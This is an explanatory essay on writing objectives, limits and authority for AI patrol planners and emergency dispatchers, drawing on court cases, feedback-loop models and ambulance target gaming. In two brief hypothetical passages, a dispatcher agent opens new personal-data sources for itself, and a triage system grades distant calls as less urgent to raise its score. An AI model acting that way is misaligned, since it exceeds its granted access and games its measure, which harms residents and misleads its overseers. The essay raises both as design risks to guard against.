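# Specifying liberty-respecting objectives for AI systems in law enforcement and emergency response

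## What these systems optimise, and how their powers can grow

Police forces, ambulance services and fire brigades use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide where to send patrols, which faces and number plates to check, which emergency call to answer first and which records to search. People build or instruct each system to pursue a goal, such as reducing burglaries, finding more suspects or shortening waits. The choice of goal affects civil liberties because the police can stop, search and detain people. A system that guides officers affects how often they use those powers and on whom, even when an officer makes every final decision. Its designers therefore have to state what they want it to achieve and make sure that it does not gain power over people that no legislature, council or court has granted.

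### The systems in use

Patrol-planning systems forecast where crime will happen, based on the observation that crime clusters in a small number of places. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), the idea of "predictive policing" took hold in the late 2000s, when the Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working on forecasts with federal officials. ResourceRouter, a current product from the American company SoundThinking, uses local data and machine learning to estimate the risk of crimes across a city during an officer's shift, then turns the estimates into a daily patrol plan, according to the company's *ResourceRouter Citizens Guide* (2023). In SoundThinking's own publicity, the operations chief of the police in South Bend, Indiana, credits the software with reducing violent crime. Independent evidence for patrol forecasting is weaker.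 Van Brakel, in *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe*, found the evaluations inconclusive. She also reports that journalists checked 23,631 predictions that an older product, Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted kind.

Other software scores people. From 2016 to 2021, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated people under arrest as low, medium or high risk of reoffending within two years. Those rated low or medium were eligible for a rehabilitation programme and avoided prosecution if they completed it, so the score directly affected who faced a criminal charge. *Policing and artificial intelligence* (Muir and O'Connell, 2025), a report for the British think tank the Police Foundation, describes a broader practice at Avon and Somerset Police. The force uses models to estimate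 how likely a suspect is to reoffend, and how likely someone is to go missing or become a victim of stalking.

Matching systems look for a particular face or number plate. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes, software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are seeking, and officers nearby approach anyone it matches. London's Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras in the suburb of Croydon for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), or about one arrest for every 2,700 people. A trial by the capital's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).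 Licence-plate readers do the same for cars, often in networks that many forces share.

Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council lists triaging calls to 999 and 101, the emergency and non-emergency numbers, among the uses of AI in policing. In a simpler use, chatbots answer a fifth of queries to Bedfordshire Police, on matters such as property claims and animal welfare, which leaves call handlers more time for serious incidents. Some forces also send a drone to a call ahead of a patrol car. Police in Chula Vista, California, have done this since 2018, and London's police plan to use drones more, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

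The newest systems search records. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes American police departments that use AI to sort through body-camera footage, jail calls, social media records and case files. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (News From The States, 2026) reports that police in Cape May County, New Jersey, turned to AI for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy. Unlike a search box, an agent built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, can take a question, query a database, read the result and choose its next query based on what it found, perhaps dozens of times, without a person approving each step.

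### Objectives, limits and authority

The council of Port Ellery, an invented city of 400,000 people, is commissioning two systems. A patrol planner will tell police crews where to spend the hours between calls. An emergency dispatcher will rank incoming calls and choose which ambulance, fire engine, police car or drone to send. The first draft of the order asks the planner to "reduce crime" and the dispatcher to "save lives", but neither goal is yet in a form that a machine can work on.

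The council needs a specification, a full written statement of what a system is to improve, what it may not do, and who may change either. Its central part is the objective, the quantity that the system is built or instructed to maximise or minimise. Mistakes are easy to make when turning a general goal into such a quantity. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers encode safe driving as always giving way, so the car never turns at a busy junction.

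Crime is harder to encode than safe driving, because nobody observes all of it. Port Ellery will have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wants, such as arrests in place of crime or arrival time in place of lives saved. Real police forces also use proxies. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force uses face matching to prevent crime, find wanted criminals and safeguard vulnerable people, but the result the force reported from Croydon was a number of arrests. In Police1's *Expanding our capabilities* (2026), a police analyst in Columbia, South Carolina, said that detectives were 180% more likely to make an arrest when the department's Real-Time Crime Center helped with a case. Some of that gap may come from which cases detectives bring to the centre, and even a real rise in arrests could leave the amount of crime unchanged.

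The council can protect residents inside the specification in two ways. It can set a price on intrusion: a cost for interfering with people, placed inside the objective, which enough benefit can outweigh. Or it can set a limit, a condition that every permitted plan must meet whatever the benefit of breaking it. (Engineers call this a constraint.)

Suppose that plan A would prevent 10 burglaries a month and require 40 street stops, while plan B would prevent 12 and require 200. A planner that counts only burglaries picks B. If it also subtracts one-fiftieth of a burglary for each stop, A scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 and B scores 12 − 4 = 8, so it picks A. But if B could prevent 14 burglaries, it would score 10, and the planner would choose it despite the 200 stops. A limit of 100 stops a month would rule out B however many burglaries it prevented.

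The remaining term, authority, means the powers a system holds or can trigger: whom it may watch, search for, flag, stop or send officers to, and for what purpose. Port Ellery's planner can't stop anyone, but it can send officers with that power to one street rather than another. The less freely officers can ignore the planner, the more authority it has. In South Bend, supervisors track in real time whether crews complete the patrols that ResourceRouter directs, which gives its recommendations some of the force of orders.

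### Three routes of authority expansion

Authority expansion is growth in those powers, or in how intensively officers and systems use them, without a decision by the body entitled to make it. In Port Ellery that body is the council, acting within the limits of national law. If the council knowingly votes for more patrols or cameras, the decision may be unwise or even unlawful, but it isn't authority expansion in this sense.

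Policing can expand without new legal powers or any broken rules. If the objective rewards arrests, the planner will favour streets where arrests are easy, such as those for drug possession, over streets where burglars go unseen. Officers will then stop more people on the favoured streets, using powers they already have. This raises enforcement intensity for residents, meaning the probability that police stop, search or otherwise act on a member of a group in a given period. The new arrests enter the data and make the planner's choice look correct.

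A system can also seek more data or access. Muir and O'Connell's report opens with an imagined emergency call in which a woman says that a man who has been stalking her is in a nearby street. Software transcribes the call, searches police databases, finds that the man has a firearms licence and alerts the call handler. Most residents of Port Ellery would want their dispatcher to do this. But the same access covers every caller and everyone a caller names. More data often improves predictions, so a dispatcher that can open new data sources for itself will tend to score better when it does. An agent that chooses its own queries could go from the firearms register to a family's medical history without anyone having decided that an emergency call justifies it.

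The third route is function creep, in which an institution uses a system or its data for purposes that were not approved. Techdirt's *predictive policing* describes a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that units of the US Border Patrol analyse data about Americans, including financial records kept for banking, and pass the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

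London is a less clear case. After Croydon, the Metropolitan Police decided to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that the force's written policy deals mainly with mobile deployments. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop until Parliament legislates. Whether the installation counts as authority expansion depends on whether a police force is entitled to take that step by itself, which the two sides dispute.

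A safeguard may block one way a system's powers can grow and leave another open. A better objective would not prevent a police chief from handing the planner's data to another agency. Strict rules on data access could prevent that, but the planner could still increase the number of police stops.

### Interference and domination

Civil liberties protect people, first of all, from interference without lawful grounds. In February 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Metropolitan Police's revised policy on the technology, but lost in the High Court (*Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner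 of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026).

The court had to decide whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The judges held that a power may be broad as long as clear rules guard against arbitrary use. The policy allows only three kinds of deployment, and it requires crime "hotspots", the most common worry, to be based on data. Page describes how the police lay a hexagonal grid over London, score each hexagon on three years of crime figures, and designate those in the top quarter of the local command's area. The force also draws on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. The court interpreted this phrase as the organisation's evidence-based knowledge, not one officer's hunch.

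The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires more than interference being lawful. In *Republicanism* (1997) he revived an old account of freedom as the absence of domination, where domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order but could do so at any time. On this view, if Port Ellery's police chief may point a drone at any garden he likes, he dominates the residents even in a year when he never flies it. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a power reduces freedom only to the extent that it is likely to be used, so a power that nobody will ever use reduces freedom by almost nothing.

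An auditor would have to do different work depending on who is right. Interference leaves traces, and the auditor can count stops and searches in the logs. To find domination she has to read the permissions: what the system could do tomorrow, on whose word, and who could refuse. Carlo's own conduct gives some reason to look at both. Page reports that she has avoided protests and public events where police deploy the cameras. (Carter and Kramer could fairly answer that she expects the cameras to scan her, and all sides in the case accepted that the technology interferes with rights.)

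### Proportionality, suspicion and probable cause

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, a court first decides whether an interference with a right has a proper legal basis. In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), an earlier case on live facial recognition, the police lost at this stage in the Court of Appeal because they had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. Strictly, a court considers proportionality only if the interference has a proper legal basis. An interference is proportionate if it is suited to a legitimate aim, necessary for it, and not excessive for what it achieves.

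UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes the four steps as Lord Reed set them out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, a case about a British order that told financial institutions to stop dealing with an Iranian bank. "Objective" in the first step means the aim of the measure, which may differ from the quantity a machine maximises. Suppose that Port Ellery's planner sends crews to stop and search people in a handful of streets:

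1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right? Preventing burglary may well be. Meeting an arrest target is not.
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that objective? Usually this is a low bar, but the order against Bank Mellat failed to clear it. The National Archives summary of the judgment records that other comparable banks posed the same risk, so that singling out one of them was arbitrary and irrational. The planner would invite the same complaint if it concentrated stops in one district when burglary was just as common in the next.
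3. Could the city have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective? Visible patrols that stop nobody are an obvious candidate. Lord Reed cautioned that a judge can nearly always think of something a little milder, so courts leave officials some room here.
4. Do the effects on people's rights outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

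The closing words of the fourth step make evidence of effectiveness legally relevant. The rail trial scanned half a million faces and produced no arrests, which leaves little benefit to weigh against the intrusion. The High Court did not weigh such evidence in Thompson and Carlo's case, because the claimants had not challenged the policy's proportionality. London's policy has therefore passed a test of clarity, but its necessity has not been examined. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. European Union law, which no longer binds Britain, limits police use of live facial recognition to listed purposes.

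American law sets thresholds of evidence for police searches and seizures, which the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids when they are unreasonable. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop a person only on reasonable suspicion, which means the officer can state specific facts suggesting that this person is involved in a crime. An arrest or a search warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard. For searches, the Supreme Court described probable cause in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. The Court has declined to turn either standard into a percentage.

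A forecast about an area fits these standards poorly because reasonable suspicion must apply to a particular person. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, so Port Ellery's officers could not stop someone merely for standing where the planner had sent them. The area can still count alongside other facts, and the court upheld the stop in that case because the man had also run when he saw the police. The standards also don't govern whom officers choose to follow while waiting for grounds to make a stop. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a real traffic offence justifies pulling a car over whatever the officer's motive, so police who receive a driver's name from the Border Patrol's analysts can follow him until he commits one, such as failing to signal a turn, and then stop him.

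## Choosing what the system is told to improve

Port Ellery has to pick a proxy for each of its two systems. Several candidates look sensible on past data, but problems arise when a machine or a workforce optimizes hard for one of them.

### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem while studying British monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) attributes this to people behaving differently when they know someone will use their data to control them. But a proxy can also fail when everyone behaves honestly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and only one of them requires a person with something to gain.

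Chance alone can produce what they call the regressional variant. Suppose that each of 200 streets in Port Ellery has the same underlying rate of four burglaries a month. In any given month, about ten of them will record eight or more by luck. A planner that picks the worst streets will pick those ten. The next month they will average about four again, so the planner will appear to have halved burglary on those streets even if no officer went there.

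The extremal variant appears when a system pushes a proxy beyond its observed range. Within the usual range of response times, faster arrival probably saves more lives. But a dispatch system that minimised the average response time might keep every ambulance in the city centre, where most calls come from, and leave the outlying estates with none.

In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated without one causing the other. A district with many burglaries may also have many arrests, because detectives are busy there. But making more arrests, such as for drug possession, wouldn't necessarily prevent any burglaries.

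The adversarial variant involves other people's aims. Ambulance staff who fear for their jobs may alter recorded arrival times, and burglars who work out the patrol plan may move two streets over.

Patrol planning has an extra difficulty, which is that the planner helps to produce the data it learns from.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this difficulty to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas. An urn holds balls in two colours, one for each area, and their mix represents the crime records so far. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

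The model is generous to the police. The officer has no prejudices, and in each area she discovers crime at exactly the true rate. Call those rates *a* and *b*. A replacement matrix then gives the average number of balls that she adds after each kind of visit:

| | Balls added for A | Balls added for B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | *a* | 0 |
| Officer visits B | 0 | *b* |

The zeros cause the trouble, because an area without a patrol adds nothing to the records.

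With true crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, the officer at first visits the areas equally, and new balls arrive in the correct ratio of 10 to 11. But as the new balls pile up, she starts to visit the areas in that ratio too, so the difference in crime rates counts twice. New balls now arrive in the ratio 10 × 10 to 11 × 11, or 100 to 121, and A's share of them falls to 45.2%. A's share of the urn then falls too, which lowers its share of new balls again. This continues towards zero, so in the long run all the patrols go to B, although the two crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

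The model still fails when the two areas have equal crime rates. The urn then settles at a random mix whose odds depend only on the balls it held at the start. If it began with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because an earlier police chief preferred to patrol A, it will probably stay near 60 to 40, and more patrolling won't reveal that the areas are alike.

Whether the runaway result is a mistake depends on the objective. An officer who always goes to B discovers 11 crimes in 100 patrols, while one who divides her patrols between A and B in proportion to crime discovers about 10.5. If Port Ellery told its planner to maximise discovered crimes, abandoning A would earn the highest score. This would uncover about half a crime more per 100 patrols, but residents of B would see almost twice the patrols that their share of crime warrants. Better data would not help, because the problem would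 be the objective the council chose.

Real systems also learn from calls to the police, and people in A can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues therefore give discovered incidents a weight *w* and reported incidents the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. If residents report crime at the true rates, the zeros in the matrix become (1 − *w*)*b* for a visit to A and (1 − *w*)*a* for a visit to B. The urn now has a resting point, where new balls arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in it. At that point A's share of patrols, *x*, is

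*x* = (1 + *k*)/2 − √[((1 + *k*)/2)² − *ks*]

where *s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) is A's true share of crime, and *k* = (1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*) / *w*(*b* − *a*) compares the weight of all reports with the weighted gap between the areas in discoveries.

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, *k* is 21 and *x* is 11 − √111, or 46.4%, close to the true 47.6%. With 95% of the weight on discovered incidents, *k* falls to about 1.1 and A gets only 29.0% of patrols; with 99%, it gets 9%. A modest stream of reports therefore prevents the worst outcome, but the allocation is exactly right only if the planner ignores discovered incidents altogether.

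If a force feeds every record into its software, the mix of crimes in those records determines *w* by default. Householders report most of the burglaries that police know about, while police discover most of the drug possession themselves. Port Ellery could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing which offences to include before anyone adjusts an algorithm.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that filters the discovered incidents going into the forecasting software and leaves the software itself unchanged. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the crime to the records only if the two colours differ. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and that both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Officers will discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the crimes from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which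 leaves about nine from each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to members of a group they have sampled more heavily. Where the data also include reports, the correction filters only the discoveries and gives reports from the unpatrolled area their full weight.

The researchers tested this on the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading American product, using simulated drug crime in pairs of areas in Oakland, California. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value. With the filter, it fluctuated around the true share for the busiest area, which was 56.7% when paired with the second busiest area and 61.0% when paired with an area chosen at random.

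The correction depends on conditions that a city may not meet. The planner needs an accurate record of how likely each area was to get a patrol, and a force loses that record when crews depart from the plan. An area that gets no patrols produces no discoveries to give more weight to. Most importantly, discoveries and reports must both track the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and accept that the remedy may fail without it. If people in A reported only half their crimes while people in B reported all of them, a planner that relied on reports alone would give A 5/16 of the patrols, or 31%. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found the same pattern. Districts where victims seldom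 went to the police got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual level of crime.

### The Oakland simulation and later studies

The Oakland data came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (2016), by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac. They wanted to know how much police records differ from actual crime, but for most offences there is no full local count to compare them with. Drug use is a partial exception, because people are asked about it in public health surveys.

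Lum and Isaac first built a synthetic population, a set of invented residents whose age, sex, race, income and home location matched census data for Oakland. According to Whitcher's *Quantifying Injustice*, they then used a 2011 national survey to estimate the probability that a person with each profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, and used that probability to randomly mark each invented resident as a user or non-user. The resulting map showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city, varying mainly with population density. Drug arrests in 2010 were instead concentrated in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them.

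They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares of the map it would have flagged. The algorithm, which borrows from earthquake science, gives each square a background rate of crime and raises the forecast for a while after each recorded crime, as a tremor raises the chance of aftershocks. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, points out that this borrowing is risky because police officers, unlike seismographs, aren't everywhere. In Oakland the algorithm flagged the places where police already made most of their arrests. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups.

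In that run, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find no extra crime. In a second run, they raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the added crimes back into it. The gap between the forecasts for the flagged squares and those for the rest of the city then grew steadily.

PredPol objected that it didn't forecast drug crime. Its spokesman told Mic that the company left out such offences because police can enforce them selectively. Lum replied, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because an outside measure was available for comparison, and that the feedback loop would make even representative data unrepresentative. Both sides have a point. The 20% figure is an assumption that nobody measured in Oakland, and extra patrols probably uncover far more drug possession than burglary. The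 company's defence supports choosing offences carefully, but it gives no reason to trust a system whose customer adds drug arrests back in.

The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not use any forecasts that PredPol had given to a police force. PredPol's founders had responded to the study with data from Los Angeles, where people of colour made up similar shares of those arrested whether software or human analysts chose the hotspots. Such field trials can show that the software is no worse than the analysts, but not that either is fair. According to Semsar and colleagues, this trial also did not examine what happens after long use.

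PredPol no longer operates. Around 38 cities used it in 2021, according to the digital rights group EFF. The Markup's *predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reported that the company, by then called Geolitica, had announced it would close at the end of 2023, and that SoundThinking, the maker of ResourceRouter, had hired its engineers. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, another forecasting product, in 2018. SoundThinking therefore took over much of the field's expertise, and it still sells patrol plans.

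*FairSense* (2025) presents a method for simulating the long-term fairness of machine learning systems. It includes the loop as a test case and notes that a brief rise in crime or a single bad forecast can start it. Semsar and colleagues asked whether forecasting software is worse than what it replaced. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records, and compared PredPol's algorithm with traditional hotspot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest. They tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether the system learned from residents' reports or only from what officers detected.

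The traditional maps had feedback loops too. On average over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police share in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the ranking. On police share, however, the maps built from a single month of data drifted fastest in most settings. In some cases the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias seems to depend on a city's own records, so Port Ellery can't infer it from a study of another city. The Baltimore simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes there were and gives each the same 40% chance of being reported, so it could not have detected the problem that Akpinar found in Bogotá.

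### Targets set for people

None of these simulations includes people who want the numbers to look good, as real police forces do. *Targets and their unintended consequences* recounts that the Police Reform Act 2002 allowed the Home Secretary to set annual performance targets for the police in England and Wales. A force that has to show falling crime can do so by changing how it records crimes. An officer can log an attempted break-in as criminal damage or a stolen phone as lost property, or decide that no crime took place. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces were failing to record about one in five crimes reported to them. Poor training and supervision caused some of this, but some officers and staff also told the inspectors that pressure to perform was distorting their decisions.

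Downgrading crime records would make Port Ellery's planner look successful and remove crimes from the map it learns from. The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, tested the second effect by deleting between 2% and 20% of crimes from a dataset. According to Semsar and colleagues, the forecasting model changed noticeably only when the deletions were substantial, whereas adding false crimes had a noticeable effect at 10%. The forecasts may therefore change little under a fair amount of downgrading, but the objective is more vulnerable, because relabelling a tenth of burglaries cuts recorded burglary by 10%.

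Ambulance services provide fuller evidence. From 1996, England had a target for crews to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few services met it until 2002, when the government began publishing star ratings for them and the chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) found in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without public rankings, and their services continued to reach fewer than 60% of category A calls in time.

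Some of the English improvement was false. Bevan and Hood report that in a third of services, staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Inspectors found this by plotting how many calls took each length of time. In accurate data, the number of calls falls unevenly as the times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after. Most of the gain in speed was probably still real. Bevan and Hamblin cite the inspectors' estimate that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20%.

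Other distortions are harder to measure. Each service decided what counted as category A, and the proportion of emergency calls placed in it ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff alleged that some control rooms classified a call as category A only if a crew could reach it in time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. There were also claims that services had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns. The ratings set no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and the proportion of those reached within eight minutes barely changed.

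The eight-minute threshold was a poor guide to saving lives. Researchers in Scotland had studied people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and found that 6% survived to go home. They estimated that survival would rise to 8% if help came within eight minutes and 10% if it came within five. Yet under the target, arriving in five minutes counted the same as arriving in seven, and arriving just after eight counted as a failure even if the patient lived. Since the ratings did not include survival, nobody could tell how many lives the faster responses had saved.

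The cheating continued even after inspectors discovered it. An audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had failed to record times accurately. In Wiltshire, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

England replaced its ambulance response-time target in 2017. Under the old rules, the arrival of any vehicle could stop the clock, so dispatchers sometimes sent three or four to one call, and a quarter of all dispatches were called off before the crew arrived, according to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017). EMAS (2017), the ambulance service for the East Midlands, gave the example of a stroke patient who might get a fast car that stopped the clock but could not take her to hospital. Now the clock stops only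 when the most appropriate vehicle arrives. Services must reach the most serious calls in seven minutes on average, and nine in ten of them within 15 minutes, according to SECAmb's *Ambulance Response Programme*. NHS England (2017) said the change would end a culture of "hitting the target but missing the point", and based it on a trial covering 14 million calls.

An average has no cutoff at eight minutes, so changing 8:01 to 7:59 gains a service only two seconds. The 15-minute rule stops the service from neglecting a few distant patients to improve the average, although staff could be tempted to fudge times near this new threshold. Time is still the headline measure. When the East of England service met national targets this year for the first time since the pandemic, Hutchinson (2026), in *East of England Ambulance Service cuts response times by six minutes*, reported the achievement as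 a faster response to category 2 calls, the second most urgent group.

Port Ellery's dispatcher could repeat this history without intending to deceive. If one system grades the urgency of calls and is also scored on how quickly crews reach the urgent ones, training may teach it to grade distant calls as less urgent because that raises its score. The council should have a separate system or a nurse grade the calls, and score that work on whether the grades turned out to be right.

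### Comparing measures for Port Ellery

Each measure open to the council has a different group of people, or a different system, that can move it without making anyone safer.

| Measure | Who can move it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Officers, by choosing whom to stop; the planner, by choosing where they go | Arrests rise while victims report as much crime as before; minor offences make up more of the total |
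| Recorded crime | Officers who classify incidents; the planner, through discovered offences; residents who stop calling | Burglary falls in the records but not in surveys; lost property and criminal damage rise |
| Victim surveys | Whoever writes the questions and picks the sample | Response rates fall; results swing from year to year |
| Harm-weighted crime | The same people as for recorded crime, and whoever sets the weights | Offences bunch just below a boundary between weights |
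| Survival | Crews, who decide whom to try to resuscitate; bystanders and hospitals | The survival rate rises while the number of attempts falls |

Arrest counts are the worst objective for the planner, which can raise them just by redirecting patrols. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists arrest as a poor proxy for offending, and an even poorer one for offences found only through a stop and search. These offences are discovered incidents in the urn model, and residents report almost none of them, so there are few reports to weaken the feedback loop.

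Recorded crime is a much better measure if the council counts only offences that victims normally report, such as burglary and car theft. Finding drugs in people's pockets then does not improve the planner's score. Officers can still misclassify incidents, and neighbourhoods that distrust the police will still look safer than they are. An auditor can check the classification by comparing a random sample of emergency calls with what officers recorded. Underreporting caused by distrust is harder to correct, because an unreported crime leaves no call to check.

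Victim surveys capture those crimes by asking residents what has happened to them, but they are too coarse to guide patrols. If Port Ellery surveyed 2,000 residents and 40 of them (2%) had suffered a burglary in the past year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.6%. A fall from 2% to 1.5% could easily be due to chance, and the survey would show almost nothing about a single neighbourhood. Lum and Isaac turned to drug use for much the same reason, because victim surveys gave them only national estimates.

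A plain count of crimes also treats a stolen bicycle and a stabbing as equal, which harm weighting corrects. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, developed by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues, weights each offence by the prison sentence that English guidelines suggest as a starting point. A planner using such weights would have little reason to pursue petty offences. But the weighted total relies on the same crime records, and the incentive to record a serious assault as a minor one grows with the gap between their weights. Rare, serious crimes also dominate the total, so two extra murders in a year could hide a real fall in all other crime.

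Survival is the measure closest to what the council wants from the dispatcher, but survivors are few. If crews try to resuscitate 200 people a year and 8% survive, there will be 16 survivors, and chance alone could move that number anywhere from about 8 to 24. No system could learn from such data which of two ambulances to send. Bevan and Hamblin recommend using several kinds of measure together: whether ambulances carry defibrillators, how fast they arrive, and how many patients regain a pulse. If arrival times improved but the number of patients regaining a pulse did not, someone would have to explain how the service had got faster.

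The same reasoning suggests that Port Ellery should use some measures as objectives for the two systems and keep others as checks. The planner could aim to reduce the burglaries and serious violence that victims report, weighted by harm, and the dispatcher could minimise the time until a suitable vehicle arrives. Each year, people outside the police and ambulance services would compare the results with a victim survey and survival figures. Those checks should not be part of either objective or affect anyone's bonus, because they remain informative only while nobody is under pressure to improve them. Neither the objectives nor the checks would measure the burden of police stops on innocent people.

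## Putting a price on intrusion

Port Ellery's council could make the planner account for that burden by putting a price on intrusion, such as subtracting a fiftieth of a burglary for every street stop. The council would need a reason to choose a fiftieth over a fifth or a five-hundredth. Manski and Nagin (2017), in *Assessing benefits, costs, and disparate racial impacts of confrontational proactive policing*, explain what the choice involves. They model tactics such as stop-and-frisk, in which an officer stops a pedestrian, asks questions and sometimes pats down their clothing for weapons.

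### Three costs and a formula

The model covers one type of crime, one neighbourhood and one group of residents, such as men aged 18 to 24. The base crime rate, ρ (rho), is the fraction of the group that would commit the crime in a year if the police stopped nobody. The police choose the enforcement intensity, *t*, which runs from 0 (they stop nobody) to 1 (they stop everyone). They can't tell in advance who is planning a crime, but if they stop someone who is, they always foil it.

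Stops also deter people. The simplest version of the model assumes linear deterrence, meaning that attempted crime falls in a straight line as enforcement intensifies, so that a fraction ρ(1 − *t*) of the group attempts the crime. With no enforcement that is ρ, and if the police act on everyone it is zero. Society then bears three costs:

- Successful crimes cost *a* each. A share 1 − *t* of attempts escape the police, so crimes succeed at a rate of ρ(1 − *t*)².
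- Catching and punishing an offender costs *b*. The police catch offenders at a rate of ρ(1 − *t*)*t*.
- Acting on an innocent person costs *c*, the price on intrusion. Everyone who attempts no crime is innocent, and the police act on a share *t* of them, so this happens at a rate of [1 − ρ(1 − *t*)]*t*.

The best intensity is the one that makes the sum of the three as small as possible:

*t*\* = [(2*a* − *b*)ρ − *c*(1 − ρ)] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)ρ]

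If this comes out below zero, the police should stop nobody, and if it comes out above one, they should act on everyone. (The formula assumes that *a* + *c* is greater than *b*, which Manski and Nagin think is the usual case.)

The numerator is the net gain from the first stops. Catching a would-be offender saves *a* and costs *b*, and deterrence saves another *a*, which gives 2*a* − *b*. But a share 1 − ρ of the first stops fall on innocent people, at a cost of *c* each. The denominator is how quickly the gain shrinks as the number of stops grows and less crime remains to prevent.

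Suppose Port Ellery measures harm in units of one crime, so *a* = 1, and counts punishing an offender as a fifth as bad, so *b* = 0.2.

| Price on intrusion, *c* | Base crime rate | Best intensity | Innocent people acted on, per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 50% | 4,875 |
| 0.08 | 5% | 16% | 1,520 |
| 0.095 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 10% | 61% | 5,900 |

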